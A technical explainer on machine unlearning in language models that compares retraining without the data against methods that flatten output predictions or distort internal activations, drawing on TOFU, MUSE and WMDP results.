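# Making a language model uninformative on chosen inputs, and why this differs from retraining without the data

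## Background: removing data from a trained model

Machine unlearning means modifying a trained model so that some of its training data no longer affects it. Researchers first studied the problem in small classifiers, where the natural standard of success is to match a second model trained without the data. Several methods for large language models are also called unlearning, but they aim to make the model uninformative on chosen prompts, so that it outputs noise or gives every answer equal probability, whatever a model trained without the data would output.

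### From a prompt to a prediction

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of $V$ entries. It outputs the probability that each of the $V$ tokens comes next. To write a sentence, the model picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs again.

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the steps for the transformer, the standard network design for such models. The model first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention block fetches information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward block transforms the vector at each position on its own. Both blocks add their result to the vector already there. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective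 on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), the vector at a given position after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}.$$

These intermediate vectors are the model's activations, which many papers call "representations". For example, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a model with 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers.

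After the last layer the model normalises the activation and multiplies it by a matrix, which yields $V$ raw scores, one per token. These are the logits. The softmax function turns logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

For a vocabulary of three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so if all $V$ logits are equal, each token has probability $1/V$.

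What a model has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers in its matrices. Training adjusts them by gradient descent, many small steps that each lower a loss. For language models, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. Pretraining does this on trillions of tokens of general text, and fine-tuning continues it on a smaller, chosen set.

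Two quantities for comparing predictions come up constantly in this literature. Entropy measures how spread out a single prediction is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

If four tokens have probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.17. The maximum for four tokens is $\ln 4$, or 1.39, reached when each has probability 0.25. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the maximum is about 10.4.

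The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a prediction $p$ lies from another prediction $q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is 0.37 for $p = (0.9, 0.1)$ and $q = (0.5, 0.5)$, and zero when the two predictions are identical. The order matters, since swapping $p$ and $q$ gives 0.51. When $q$ is uniform over $V$ outcomes, the divergence equals $\ln V - H(p)$, so reducing it is the same as raising the entropy $H(p)$.

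### Why developers want data out

Privacy law first motivated the removal of data from trained models. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) cites Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people ask a company to delete their personal data if the company no longer needs it, processed it unlawfully, or relied on consent they have since withdrawn. Copyright is another motive. The New York Times, for example, sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training. Some developers also want to remove knowledge that nobody has a legal claim to, because it could help someone build a weapon or break into a network. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) argues that refusals are weak protection here because users can trick a model into answering, whereas a model that lacks the knowledge can't reveal it.

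The obvious remedy is to delete the documents and train again. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, consider this too expensive to be practical, especially when requests keep arriving. In their example, Alice asks for deletion and Bob asks 31 days later. If the law allows 30 days per request, the developer cannot combine the two, so each needs its own training run. A developer may also no longer have the original training pipeline or a record of what each document contained. Simply deleting the relevant weights is not an option either, because a model's knowledge is spread over many entangled weights that also serve unrelated abilities (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*).

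The reasons for removing data do not all call for the same result. Ren and colleagues suggest that data-protection law may demand real removal, while controlling the model's outputs may be enough for hazardous knowledge. Shankar and colleagues hold nearly the opposite about hazardous knowledge. They argue that the only meaningful defence is equivalence to a model that never saw the material, because a determined attacker may have the weights and can search for whatever is left. They think blocking the output suffices for copyright under standard conditions, since the harm there is verbatim reproduction. Much of this disagreement is about who the attacker is, because someone who has downloaded a model has far more ways to extract knowledge from it than someone who can only prompt a hosted one.

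### What counts as removal

The strict standard comes from Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, who build on older definitions. Let $D$ be the full training data and $F$ the forget set, the part whose influence has to go. The retain set is everything else, $R = D \setminus F$. Training involves chance, for instance in the starting weights and the order of the examples, so running it many times on $R$ would give many slightly different models. Write $\Theta_R$ for a model drawn from that collection (a retrained model) and $\mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)$ for the distribution over the whole collection. An unlearning procedure takes the model trained on $D$, together with $F$, and returns an altered model $\Theta'$. It achieves exact unlearning if, for every $D$ and every $F$,

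$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta') = \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R).$$

No practical method reaches this on a large language model. Approximate unlearning therefore asks only that the two distributions lie within some tolerance $\tau$ of each other:

$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'), \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau.$$

Yoon and colleagues leave the choice of distance open. It can compare weights, or it can compare behaviour, say the predictions of both models on a set of prompts. One common version borrows from differential privacy, a theory of how much an output can reveal about any single record. It requires that for every set $S$ of possible models

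$$\Pr[\Theta' \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\Theta_R \in S] + \delta,$$

and the same with $\Theta'$ and $\Theta_R$ exchanged. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, no property of the model can be more than about 10.5 per cent likelier under unlearning than under retraining, or the other way round.

These definitions don't specify whether the model still answers questions about $F$. Ren and colleagues also define the task as minimising the distance to the retrained model's output distribution, but they infer from the formula that the unlearned model should reveal as little as possible about the forgotten data. This follows only if the retain set contains no information about the subject. If a newspaper article is in the forget set and three other newspapers' reports of the same event are in the retain set, a retrained model may describe the event quite well, and by the definition the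 unlearned model should too.

### Other ways to stop a model answering

A developer who cannot afford the retrained model cannot directly minimise the distance to it, so practical methods optimise something else.

The simplest method, gradient ascent, trains the model to increase its loss on the forget set, which makes the original answers less likely. Without a constraint, it soon ruins the model. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) begins like gradient ascent but is gentler, because its effect on an example weakens as that example's probability falls below its original value. Both methods usually include a retain term, which either continues normal training on retain examples or penalises the KL divergence between the altered and original models' predictions on those examples.

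Overwriting methods train the model to assert something else about the same person or fact. Refusal training teaches it to decline to answer. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) did this in *TOFU* by pairing questions from the forget set with a hundred variants of "I do not know the answer". Filtering at run time does not change the model's weights. Instead, separate software screens prompts and outputs, or a rule blocks certain tokens while the model is writing.

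Flattening and representation distortion also belong on this list, but they aim at a different end state. Flattening trains the model's next-token prediction on forget prompts towards the uniform distribution, so that its entropy rises towards $\ln V$. Gradient ascent, by contrast, lowers the probability of the right answer without specifying where that probability should go. Representation distortion trains the model so that activations in a middle layer move away from their normal values on forget inputs, often towards a random vector called the steering target. The later layers then receive activations they cannot use. Both families add a retain term to keep the model normal on other inputs.

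Yoon and colleagues class both families as "obfuscation" and would not call either "unlearning". The dispute is about terminology, but it reflects a real difference in method, since neither training objective refers to the retrained model. That alone does not prove that the results differ, because a method could produce a model close to the retrained one without being trained to match it. Testing this requires cases for which the retrained model exists.

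### Three test beds

*K-Bench* (2026) names TOFU, MUSE and WMDP as the dominant benchmarks for evaluating unlearning. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) packages all three in one software toolkit. TOFU and MUSE both reduce the compute needed to produce a retrained model. Their designers take a pretrained model that has never seen the data and teach it the data in a short fine-tuning run, so retraining means repeating only that run.

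For TOFU, Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question–answer pairs about each, 4,000 in all. Using invented authors let the team control where a model's knowledge of them came from, provided the profiles did not resemble text already on the web. A trial batch of 50 authors did not fully meet this condition. Most had birth years in the 1970s, and their books had titles full of "echoes", "shadows" and "whispers". The team then fixed each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' professions in advance and seeded the book titles with words from a catalogue of real books, which made the profiles much more varied.

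Fine-tuning on the 4,000 pairs raised the overlap in wording between the correct answers and those of Llama-2-7B, a model with seven billion weights, from 0.36 to 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 of the invented authors (1, 5 or 10 per cent of the data), and the reference is the same pretrained model fine-tuned on only the remaining authors. Maini and colleagues call it a "retain model" because they did not repeat the pretraining. The invented authors appear nowhere in the pretraining data, so repeating the fine-tuning is enough to produce a model that never saw the forget set. All their experiments ran on two graphics cards, and later work often uses even smaller models, such as the one-billion-weight Llama-3.2 in *Forget What Comes Next* (2026).

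The TOFU data are smaller and cleaner than the data in real deletion requests. MUSE, by Lee and colleagues, uses two collections of real text. The news collection consists of BBC articles from after August 2023, divided at random into a forget set of 0.8 million tokens, a retain set of 1.6 million and a hold-out set that no model trains on. The starting model for news is Llama-2-7B, chosen because its release predates the articles. In the books collection, the forget set is the Harry Potter series (1.1 million tokens) and the retain set is 0.5 million tokens from a fan-written encyclopaedia about the series. The starting model for books had not been pretrained on the novels. GPT-4 wrote questions and answers from excerpts of both collections. For each collection, one model trains on the forget and retain sets, and a reference model trains on the retain set alone. The reference model for books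 has therefore trained on a good deal of text about Harry Potter, though not on the novels, so it would be odd to expect it to know nothing about them.

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a set of four-choice questions on knowledge that could help an attacker. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. To avoid publishing a guide for attackers, Li and colleagues asked about precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous knowledge and left out the most sensitive facts. An early version had 4,157 questions. The version published in *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668, which *ICCU* (2026) breaks down into 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Random guessing gets a quarter of the questions right.

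The questions are used only for testing. For training, the biology forget set consists of the research papers the question writers worked from, and the cybersecurity forget set consists of passages from GitHub, a site for sharing code. Chemistry has no public forget set (*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, 2024), so experiments usually leave it out. Li and colleagues also collected harmless biology and computing texts as retain sets, but found that their method worked better with general encyclopaedia articles, because retain texts too close to the forget set tended to reteach the model what it had just lost.

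WMDP does not include a retrained model for comparison. The test model, usually Zephyr-7B, acquired its hazardous knowledge during general training, not fine-tuning, so a true reference would require pretraining again on filtered data. It is also unclear what the filter should remove. *SHRED* (2026) checks whether any long word from each correct answer appears anywhere in the forget texts. In biology, 92.9 per cent of the questions pass, but in cybersecurity only 46.1 per cent do, and many of the matches are coincidental. The test is crude, and it automatically fails answers made up of short words or numbers. But one shared long word is enough to pass, and more than half of the cybersecurity questions still fail, so a model retrained without exactly those texts might still answer many of them.

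## Training the model towards uniform predictions

Flattening has its roots in image classification, where a network chooses one label for a picture from a short list. Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2021), in *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, gave the forget images randomly chosen wrong labels and carried on training. Random labels flatten a prediction because no single answer pays off. If each label is a fresh, uniform draw from $C$ classes, the average loss on an image is

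$$-\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C} \ln p_i,$$

which is lowest when every $p_i$ equals $1/C$. With ten classes, the network learns to give each label 10 per cent. The result changes if the draw leaves out the correct label. The best prediction then gives the nine wrong labels 11 per cent each and the right one nothing, so the network does worse on the forget images than blind guessing would.

*Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?* (Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues, 2023) replaced the random labels with the outputs of a "bad teacher", an untrained network with random weights. The network that must forget is trained to match the bad teacher's probabilities on the images to be forgotten and the original network's probabilities on the rest. The bad teacher cannot pass on anything about the images to be forgotten because it has never learned from any image.

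A language model is also a classifier. Its labels are the tokens in its vocabulary, and it makes a new prediction at every position in the text. The same idea therefore applies, but on a much larger scale, because a single answer may involve dozens of predictions, each over tens of thousands of tokens.

### The maximum-entropy loss

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, adapted the untrained teacher to language models. They don't run an untrained model during training. They assume that such a model guesses at random, and use the uniform distribution $U$ in its place. For a question and answer with $T$ tokens between them, where $p_t$ is the model's prediction at position $t$, the forget loss is

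$$L_{\text{ME}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,U).$$

Each term equals $\ln V - H(p_t)$, so the only way to lower the loss is to raise the average entropy. The loss reaches zero when every prediction is uniform.

The sum includes the tokens of the question, whereas most earlier methods applied their forget loss only to the answer. When Yuan and colleagues applied their loss only to the answer, performance on the retain set became less stable during training. The full objective is $\alpha L_{\text{ME}}$ plus the ordinary next-token loss on the retain set, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the flattening. On TOFU, raising $\alpha$ to about 0.1 improved forgetting, and raising it further made little difference. The model's other abilities changed little with $\alpha$, apart from a slight decline at high values on the smallest forget set.

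$L_{\text{ME}}$ always lies between 0 and $\ln V$. Gradient ascent has no such floor. It minimises $\ln p$ for the original answer, so cutting a token's probability from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the loss by 6.9, and another thousandfold cut lowers it by 6.9 again. The pressure doesn't ease off either. The gradient on the correct token's logit has size $1-p$, which is largest when the token is already all but impossible. With the entropy loss, the gradient on logit $i$ is

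$$p_i\,(\ln p_i + H(p)),$$

which is zero for every token once the prediction is uniform. Flattening therefore has an end point, whereas gradient ascent goes on damaging the model until someone stops it or the retain term holds it back.

### Why the target is an untrained model

Yuan and colleagues reject the obvious target, a model retrained without the data, for two reasons, one of which is that nobody knows how it would behave. Retraining is expensive, and finding every relevant passage in a huge training corpus is hard, so a developer can't build the retrained model or predict its answers.

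Yuan and colleagues also think a retrained model's behaviour would be undesirable. TOFU supplies a retrained model, so they examined its answers to questions about the authors it never saw, and found that it makes things up. In the true answer about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's parents, the father is a civil engineer and the mother is unemployed, but in the retrained model's answer the father is a makeup artist and the mother is a research scientist. GPT-4o, acting as judge, classed 74 per cent of the model's answers on the forget set as hallucinations, meaning direct answers that contradict the facts. Yuan and colleagues worry that a person who asks for deletion could then find the model still making confident, false claims about them. Other people might believe the claims, and the person might have to publish the true facts to correct them.

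An untrained model avoids both problems because its predictions don't depend on any data and its target distribution is known in advance. The worry about inventing answers is fair, but what a model should do when it lacks knowledge is a separate question from whether the knowledge is gone. The same worry would apply just as much to questions about a person who never appeared in the training data.

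An untrained model's predictions are also only approximately uniform. When Yuan and colleagues gave Llama-2 random weights and asked it for book titles by Takashi Nakamura, one of the invented authors, it repeated the Portuguese word "depois" over and over, presumably because that token happened to have a slightly higher logit than the others. The model they trained towards uniform predictions similarly repeated a single Cyrillic letter. A model trained with NPO still named two of the four correct titles.

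### Results on invented authors and real people

Yuan and colleagues score each method on two scales from 0 to 1. Forget efficacy is one minus the average of five measures, such as the overlap in wording between the model's answer and the correct one. Model utility is a harmonic mean of similar measures on material the model should still handle well, so a near-zero value on any of them brings the score close to zero.

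On TOFU, with 10 per cent of the authors in the forget set, flattening reached an efficacy of 0.95 and a utility of 0.74. Gradient ascent with the same retain training had nearly the same efficacy (0.93), but its utility was only 0.56. NPO had the same utility as gradient ascent and lower efficacy (0.77). The gap widened when deletion requests came one after another. Over ten rounds, each removing 1 per cent of the authors, utility fell almost to zero at some point for every other method except one form of refusal training. Flattening kept its utility high throughout, and also over nine rounds of 10 per cent each.

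The more realistic test targeted 20 real people whom Llama-3-8B-Instruct had learned a lot about in its general training. The forget set consisted of the model's own answers to 20 questions about each person. The retain set covered 20 other people, and a further 20 were used to measure utility. The last column of the table gives the score on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz with short answers.

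| Method | Forget efficacy | Model utility | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| NPO | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Refusal training | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Refusal training with answer preservation | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.34 |

All the altered models in the table except the one in the last row were also trained normally on the retain set. The last model was trained instead with Yuan and colleagues' own retain term, which keeps the original answer to a retain question more probable than a refusal.

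On TriviaQA, six of the eight rival variants scored below 0.09. Yuan and colleagues suspect that this is because TriviaQA, like the forget set, consists of short factual questions, so a model that learns to stop answering questions about 20 people can easily stop answering short questions altogether. Flattening mostly avoided this, but utility on people outside the forget set still fell from 0.61 to 0.49, and accuracy on school-level maths problems fell from 0.76 to 0.70.

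The advantage on TriviaQA also depends on the training method. Yuan and colleagues repeated the test with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Flattening then scored 0.44 on TriviaQA, slightly below the two refusal methods in the table, which scored 0.46 and 0.47.

Forget efficacy measures output failure, so a model that emits gibberish scores close to the maximum by design. The real-world test has no retrained Llama-3 for comparison, but TOFU has a retrained model and a score based on it, called forget quality. For each forget question, a ratio measures how likely a model is to give the correct answer relative to wrong ones. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares these ratios between the altered and retrained models. A value near 1 means the test detects no difference between the two models, and a value below 0.05 means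 it detects one.

For the flattened model, forget quality was $2 \times 10^{-13}$ after the first pass through the forget set, 0.29 after the second, $7 \times 10^{-15}$ after the third and $2 \times 10^{-17}$ after the fifth. The score was high after the second pass because the probability of the correct answers had dropped to the retrained model's level, and it fell again as that probability kept dropping. Yuan and colleagues treat this swing as a fault in the score, because the model's output was already gibberish after the second pass and hardly changed afterwards. One would also expect such a swing when training towards a target other than the retrained model.

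### Flattening the logits directly

In *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025) kept the uniform target but changed the loss and the way training balances forgetting against retention.

Their loss works on the logits, before the softmax. Let $z_{t,k}$ be the logit of token $k$ at position $t$. The logit margin is the distance from the largest logit to the average of all of them:

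$$m_t = \max_k z_{t,k} - \frac{1}{V}\sum_{k=1}^{V} z_{t,k}.$$

The forget loss is the average of $m_t^2$ over the tokens of the answer, where the margin $m_t$ is the largest logit at token $t$ minus the mean logit. For example, the logits 2, 1 and 0 have a mean of 1, so the margin is $2 - 1 = 1$. The margin is zero only if all the logits are equal, so a loss of zero means the prediction is uniform at every token of the answer.

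Entesari and colleagues prefer the margin to entropy partly because it needs only a maximum and an average, not logarithms of the softmax over the whole vocabulary. They also point out that the gradient of an entropy loss fades as the prediction becomes uniform, and say that the margin loss keeps a nonzero gradient there. The margin loss's gradient also fades, since any smooth loss has a zero gradient at its minimum, but it is much larger near uniform. There, the entropy loss has a gradient of about $d/V$ on a logit that lies $d$ above the average, while the squared margin has a gradient of about $2d$ on the top logit. Both shrink in proportion to $d$, but for a vocabulary of $V = 128{,}256$ tokens the margin's gradient is more than 250,000 times larger. This matters because the retain gradient does not shrink in the same way, so it can outweigh a small forget gradient.

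#### A ceiling on the most probable token

A small margin also limits how much probability the most likely token can have. Suppose the margin at some position is $\delta$, and write $\bar z$ for the average logit. The top logit is then $\bar z + \delta$. All $V$ logits add up to $V\bar z$, so the other $V-1$ add up to $(V-1)\bar z - \delta$ and have an average of

$$\bar z - \frac{\delta}{V-1}.$$

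The top logit therefore lies above the average of the others by

$$\delta + \frac{\delta}{V-1} = \frac{V}{V-1}\,\delta.$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by $e^{z_{\text{top}}}$ gives the top token's probability as

$$p_{\text{top}} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{i \ne \text{top}} e^{z_i - z_{\text{top}}}}.$$

The exponential function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the average of several exponentials is at least the exponential of the average. The sum in the denominator is therefore smallest when the other $V-1$ logits are all equal, and so

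$$p_{\text{top}} \le \frac{1}{1 + (V-1)\,e^{-\frac{V}{V-1}\delta}}.$$

For the logits 2, 1 and 0, the bound is 0.69 and the actual probability is 0.67. With Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and a margin of 5, the exponential is about 0.0067 and the denominator about 865, so the top token has a probability of at most about 0.12 per cent. This is tiny, though up to 148 times the token's probability under a uniform prediction.

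The bound loosens quickly as the margin grows. At a margin of 10 the top token can have nearly 15 per cent of the probability, and at a margin of $\ln V$, or 11.8, about half. Even a very low ceiling limits only the model's confidence and doesn't guarantee that the model is uninformative, because the order of the tokens can survive. If the correct answer still has the highest logit, even if only slightly, a program that always picks the most probable token will print it.

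#### A limit in place of a fixed weight

Most methods add the forget and retain losses together with a fixed weight. Entesari and colleagues object that the right weight is hard to guess, and that the sum rewards the model for improving on the retain set, where it already does well. It is enough for performance there not to get much worse. They therefore minimise the forget loss subject to a limit on the retain loss:

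$$L_{\text{retain}} \le \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = (1 + a)\,L_{\text{retain}}^{\text{original}}.$$

With $a = 0.1$, the retain loss may rise to 10 per cent above its original value. The developer chooses how much damage to accept, and training sets the weight. To do this, the algorithm combines the two losses into one quantity (the Lagrangian),

$$L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda\,(L_{\text{retain}} - \varepsilon),$$

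and adjusts $\lambda$ as it goes along:

1. For a few passes through the data, train the model on the combined quantity with $\lambda$ fixed at a starting value. This is the warm start.
2. Take a batch of forget examples and a batch of retain examples, and change the model's weights by one gradient step that lowers the combined quantity.
3. Compare the batch's retain loss with the limit and replace $\lambda$ with $\max(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(L_{\text{retain}} - \varepsilon))$, where $\eta$ is a small step size.
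4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until training ends.

Suppose the limit is 0.6 and $\eta$ is 0.5. A retain loss of 0.8 then raises $\lambda$ by 0.1, so the next step gives the retain loss more weight. A retain loss of 0.5 lowers $\lambda$ by 0.05. If $\lambda$ reaches zero, the model trains on the forget loss alone until the retain loss rises above the limit. This is called a primal-dual method because it alternates between updating the model's weights (the primal variables) and updating the multiplier $\lambda$ (the dual variable).

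This method is guaranteed to find the best permitted solution only when both losses are convex in the variables being optimised. As Entesari and colleagues acknowledge, the losses are not convex in a neural network's weights, so training steers towards the limit but may overshoot it.

On TOFU, the method had the highest forget-success score on all four models tested, but its answers to questions about the data to be forgotten were less fluent. The paper did not test whether a clever prompt or further training brings the knowledge back.

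### Flattening only some positions and tokens

Later researchers mostly kept flattening the model's predictions but looked for ways to do less of it, because flattening every position also trains the model to be unsure of ordinary words it needs everywhere else. In the answer "Stephen King's first published novel is *Carrie*", for example, only *Carrie* is sensitive, but flattening every position also makes the model unsure of "is" and "novel".

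*Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) introduces PALU, which restricts the flattening to certain positions and certain tokens. A separate language model first marks the sensitive stretches of each answer. PALU flattens the predictions for the first three tokens of each stretch and leaves the rest alone, on the theory that a model that can't start the sensitive phrase won't finish it. On the ordinary words between stretches, a KL term keeps the predictions close to those of the original model.

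At each chosen position, PALU flattens only the 5,000 tokens to which the original model gave the highest logits. The loss for a position is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i \in \text{top } K} (z_i - c)^2,$$

where $K$ is 5,000 and $c$ is the average of all the model's current logits. Each of the selected logits sinks towards this average. If $K$ covered the whole vocabulary, the loss would be the variance of the logits.

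This saves computation, because the gradient of the forget loss covers 5,000 tokens per position instead of 32,000 for Llama-2 or about 128,000 for Llama 3. The saving over a whole training run must be proportionally smaller, since the model still has to process the text and the KL term on ordinary words still uses the full vocabulary.

Restricting PALU's loss to the top logit alone ($K = 1$) made model utility collapse to about 0.0001, which Zhai and colleagues attribute to probability moving to synonyms. Entesari and colleagues' loss also acts on the top logit but doesn't cause this collapse, probably because it identifies the top token again at every step, whereas PALU chooses its tokens once, from the original model, and keeps acting on them even after other tokens have become more likely.

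Zhai and colleagues compared PALU with the full flattening of Entesari and colleagues on TOFU, with 5 per cent of the authors in the forget set. On Llama-2-7B, forget quality was 0.71 for PALU and 0.002 for full flattening. Model utility was 0.62 for PALU, 0.51 for full flattening and 0.63 for the retrained model. The gaps between the two methods were narrower on Llama-3.1-8B, where PALU had a forget quality of 0.92 and a utility of 0.62, and full flattening had 0.52 and 0.57.

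It isn't clear that the restrictions produced these large differences. When Zhai and colleagues flattened predictions over the full vocabulary, or across the full answer, forgetting was about as good as with the restrictions. This supports their claim that the extra flattening is unnecessary, but it also suggests that PALU's lead is due in good part to its other features, such as the KL term on ordinary words and the choice of $c$. Aiming for a strictly uniform prediction did worse than aiming for the average logit.

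PALU's model also differs from the retrained one, despite its high forget quality. Zhai and colleagues ran membership tests, which use a model's loss to infer whether it trained on a text. One test measures how often a forget example is rated more likely to be training data than an unseen example. On Llama-3.1-8B, the score was 0.36 for the retrained model and 0.14 for PALU, so PALU had made the forget examples look less like training data than ordinary unseen text does. Zhai and colleagues say this fits a method that prioritizes strong suppression over matching the retrained model. PALU also never trains on the later tokens of a sensitive phrase, so a user who already knows the first few words and types them in may get the rest.

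### Stopping once the model is unsure enough

Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, restrict flattening in a different way. BLADE covers the whole vocabulary, but leaves a position alone once its prediction is uncertain enough. The loss, called clamped entropy, is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \max\big(0,\ \tau \ln V - H(p_t)\big),$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens in the forget text and $\tau$ is a fraction between 0 and 1. With a vocabulary of 32,000 and a $\tau$ of, say, 0.9, the threshold is an entropy of 9.3. That is the entropy of an even guess among about 11,300 tokens. Once a position reaches the threshold, its gradient is exactly zero. The unclamped loss keeps pushing every position towards the full 32,000, which disturbs weights that other knowledge depends on and gains very little.

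The rest of BLADE protects the retain set. Before each forgetting step, the model takes several ordinary training steps on retain examples to repair earlier damage. A multiplier enforces a limit on the retain loss, like the $\lambda$ of Entesari and colleagues, but this one rises quickly when the loss exceeds the limit and comes down slowly. BLADE trains only LoRA matrices, which amount to about 0.2 per cent of the weights in a seven-billion-weight model.

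Toufikuzzaman and colleagues compared BLADE with full flattening on a composite score, the harmonic mean of how much the model retains and how thoroughly it fails on the forget set. The TOFU rows in the table are for Llama-3.2-1B and the MUSE rows for Llama-2-7B.

| Test | BLADE | Full flattening | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, 1% forget set | 0.808 | 0.690 | 0.655 |
| TOFU, 5% forget set | 0.800 | 0.740 | 0.676 |
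| TOFU, 10% forget set | 0.803 | 0.797 | 0.677 |
| MUSE, books | 0.818 | 0.600 | 0.739 |
| MUSE, news | 0.544 | 0.577 | 0.660 |

BLADE's lead on TOFU shrinks as the forget set grows. On the three-billion-parameter model, full flattening scores slightly higher with the 5 and 10 per cent forget sets. The retrained model scores lower than both methods on every TOFU row, because the composite score rewards failure on the forget set rather than resemblance to a model that never saw it.

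Full flattening also scores highest on the news articles, but its score fell to 0.005 when the forget set was four times as large, and from 0.58 to 0.02 after two successive deletion requests. BLADE stayed between 0.52 and 0.55 throughout, including after four successive requests. This stability probably matters more than the differences in the table to a developer who expects a steady stream of requests.

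The clamp helps, but most of BLADE's stability seems to come from the limits on what training may change. On the books collection, removing the clamp lowered the composite score from 0.823 to 0.780. Training all the weights instead of the LoRA matrices lowered it to 0.459, and removing the limit on the retain loss lowered it to 0.233. Each figure comes from a single run, so the clamp's effect, the smallest of the three, could be partly noise.

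Toufikuzzaman and colleagues also tried the logit-margin loss inside BLADE, and the model collapsed completely. They attribute the collapse to the loss being unbounded, whereas Entesari and colleagues list boundedness among its advantages. Both descriptions are partly right. The squared margin can't go below zero, so unlike gradient ascent it has a definite end point. But unlike clamped entropy, which has both a lower and an upper limit, it has no upper limit. Its gradient also grows with the margin, so a very confident prediction can produce a very large first step.

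BLADE uses between half and a fifth of the memory of the other methods but usually takes 1.5 to 2 times as long. It is also less resistant to someone who has the weights and can fine-tune the model on the original forget data.

### Flattening only the words that carry the fact

In October 2026, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, built flattening into a method that learns from the model's own answers. PALU and BLADE train on fixed texts from the forget set. Xu and colleagues have the model write its own reply to each forget question, and then raise the entropy only where the reply contains a "knowledge token", a word that directly states the fact. In the Stephen King example, that is *Carrie*. The loss is

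$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}(y_t \in K_f)\,H(p_t)\right],$$

where $y_t$ is the token the model wrote at position $t$ and $K_f$ is a list of knowledge tokens drawn up from the forget set beforehand. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for tokens on the list and 0 for all others. To save time, the entropy calculation uses only the most probable tokens, which hold nearly all the probability at these positions anyway.

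A model can express the same fact in many sentences, so a method that trains on one fixed wording may miss the others. Training on the model's own replies flattens its predictions wherever the fact appears in those replies.

Flattening is one of three parts of the method. The second uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to scores on its output. On forget questions, knowledge tokens score −1 and refusal words score +1, and on retain questions the signs are reversed. Xu and colleagues add flattening because training on these scores alone can leave the model confident in a related wrong answer. The third part gives the model extra training on retain examples that resemble the forget set, since performance on these is damaged most.

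Unlike Yuan and colleagues, Xu and colleagues take the retrained model as the ideal. They treat high entropy as a stand-in for it because models are less certain about invented facts than about memorised ones. That supports raising the entropy to some degree, but their loss has no threshold like BLADE's and keeps falling until entropy reaches its maximum. They report forget scores up to 30.5 per cent higher than those of the best earlier method. This figure is for all three parts of the method together, so it doesn't show how much flattening contributes or whether flattening only knowledge tokens works better than flattening all tokens.

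## Distorting the model's internal activations

Representation distortion changes a model's predictions by altering the activations in a middle layer. Its best-known form is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues published with the WMDP questions. They called it CUT in an early version of their paper.

### The RMU loss

RMU uses two copies of the model, one frozen and one that training alters. Let $h_0(x)$ be the frozen copy's activation at a chosen layer for a text $x$, and $h(x)$ the altered copy's activation at the same layer. In the notation of *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, slightly simplified, the loss is

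$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x \in F}\,\|h(x) - c\,u\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in R}\,\|h(x) - h_0(x)\|^2,$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the length of a vector.

The first term pulls activations on forget text towards the steering target $c\,u$. The vector $u$ has length 1 and a random direction, and the number $c$ sets the length of the target. RMU draws $u$ once, before training, and uses it for every forget text. The second term pulls activations on retain text back to their original values. Its weight $\alpha$ can be large. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) sets it to 1,200, so even a small shift in activations on retain text adds a large penalty to the loss.

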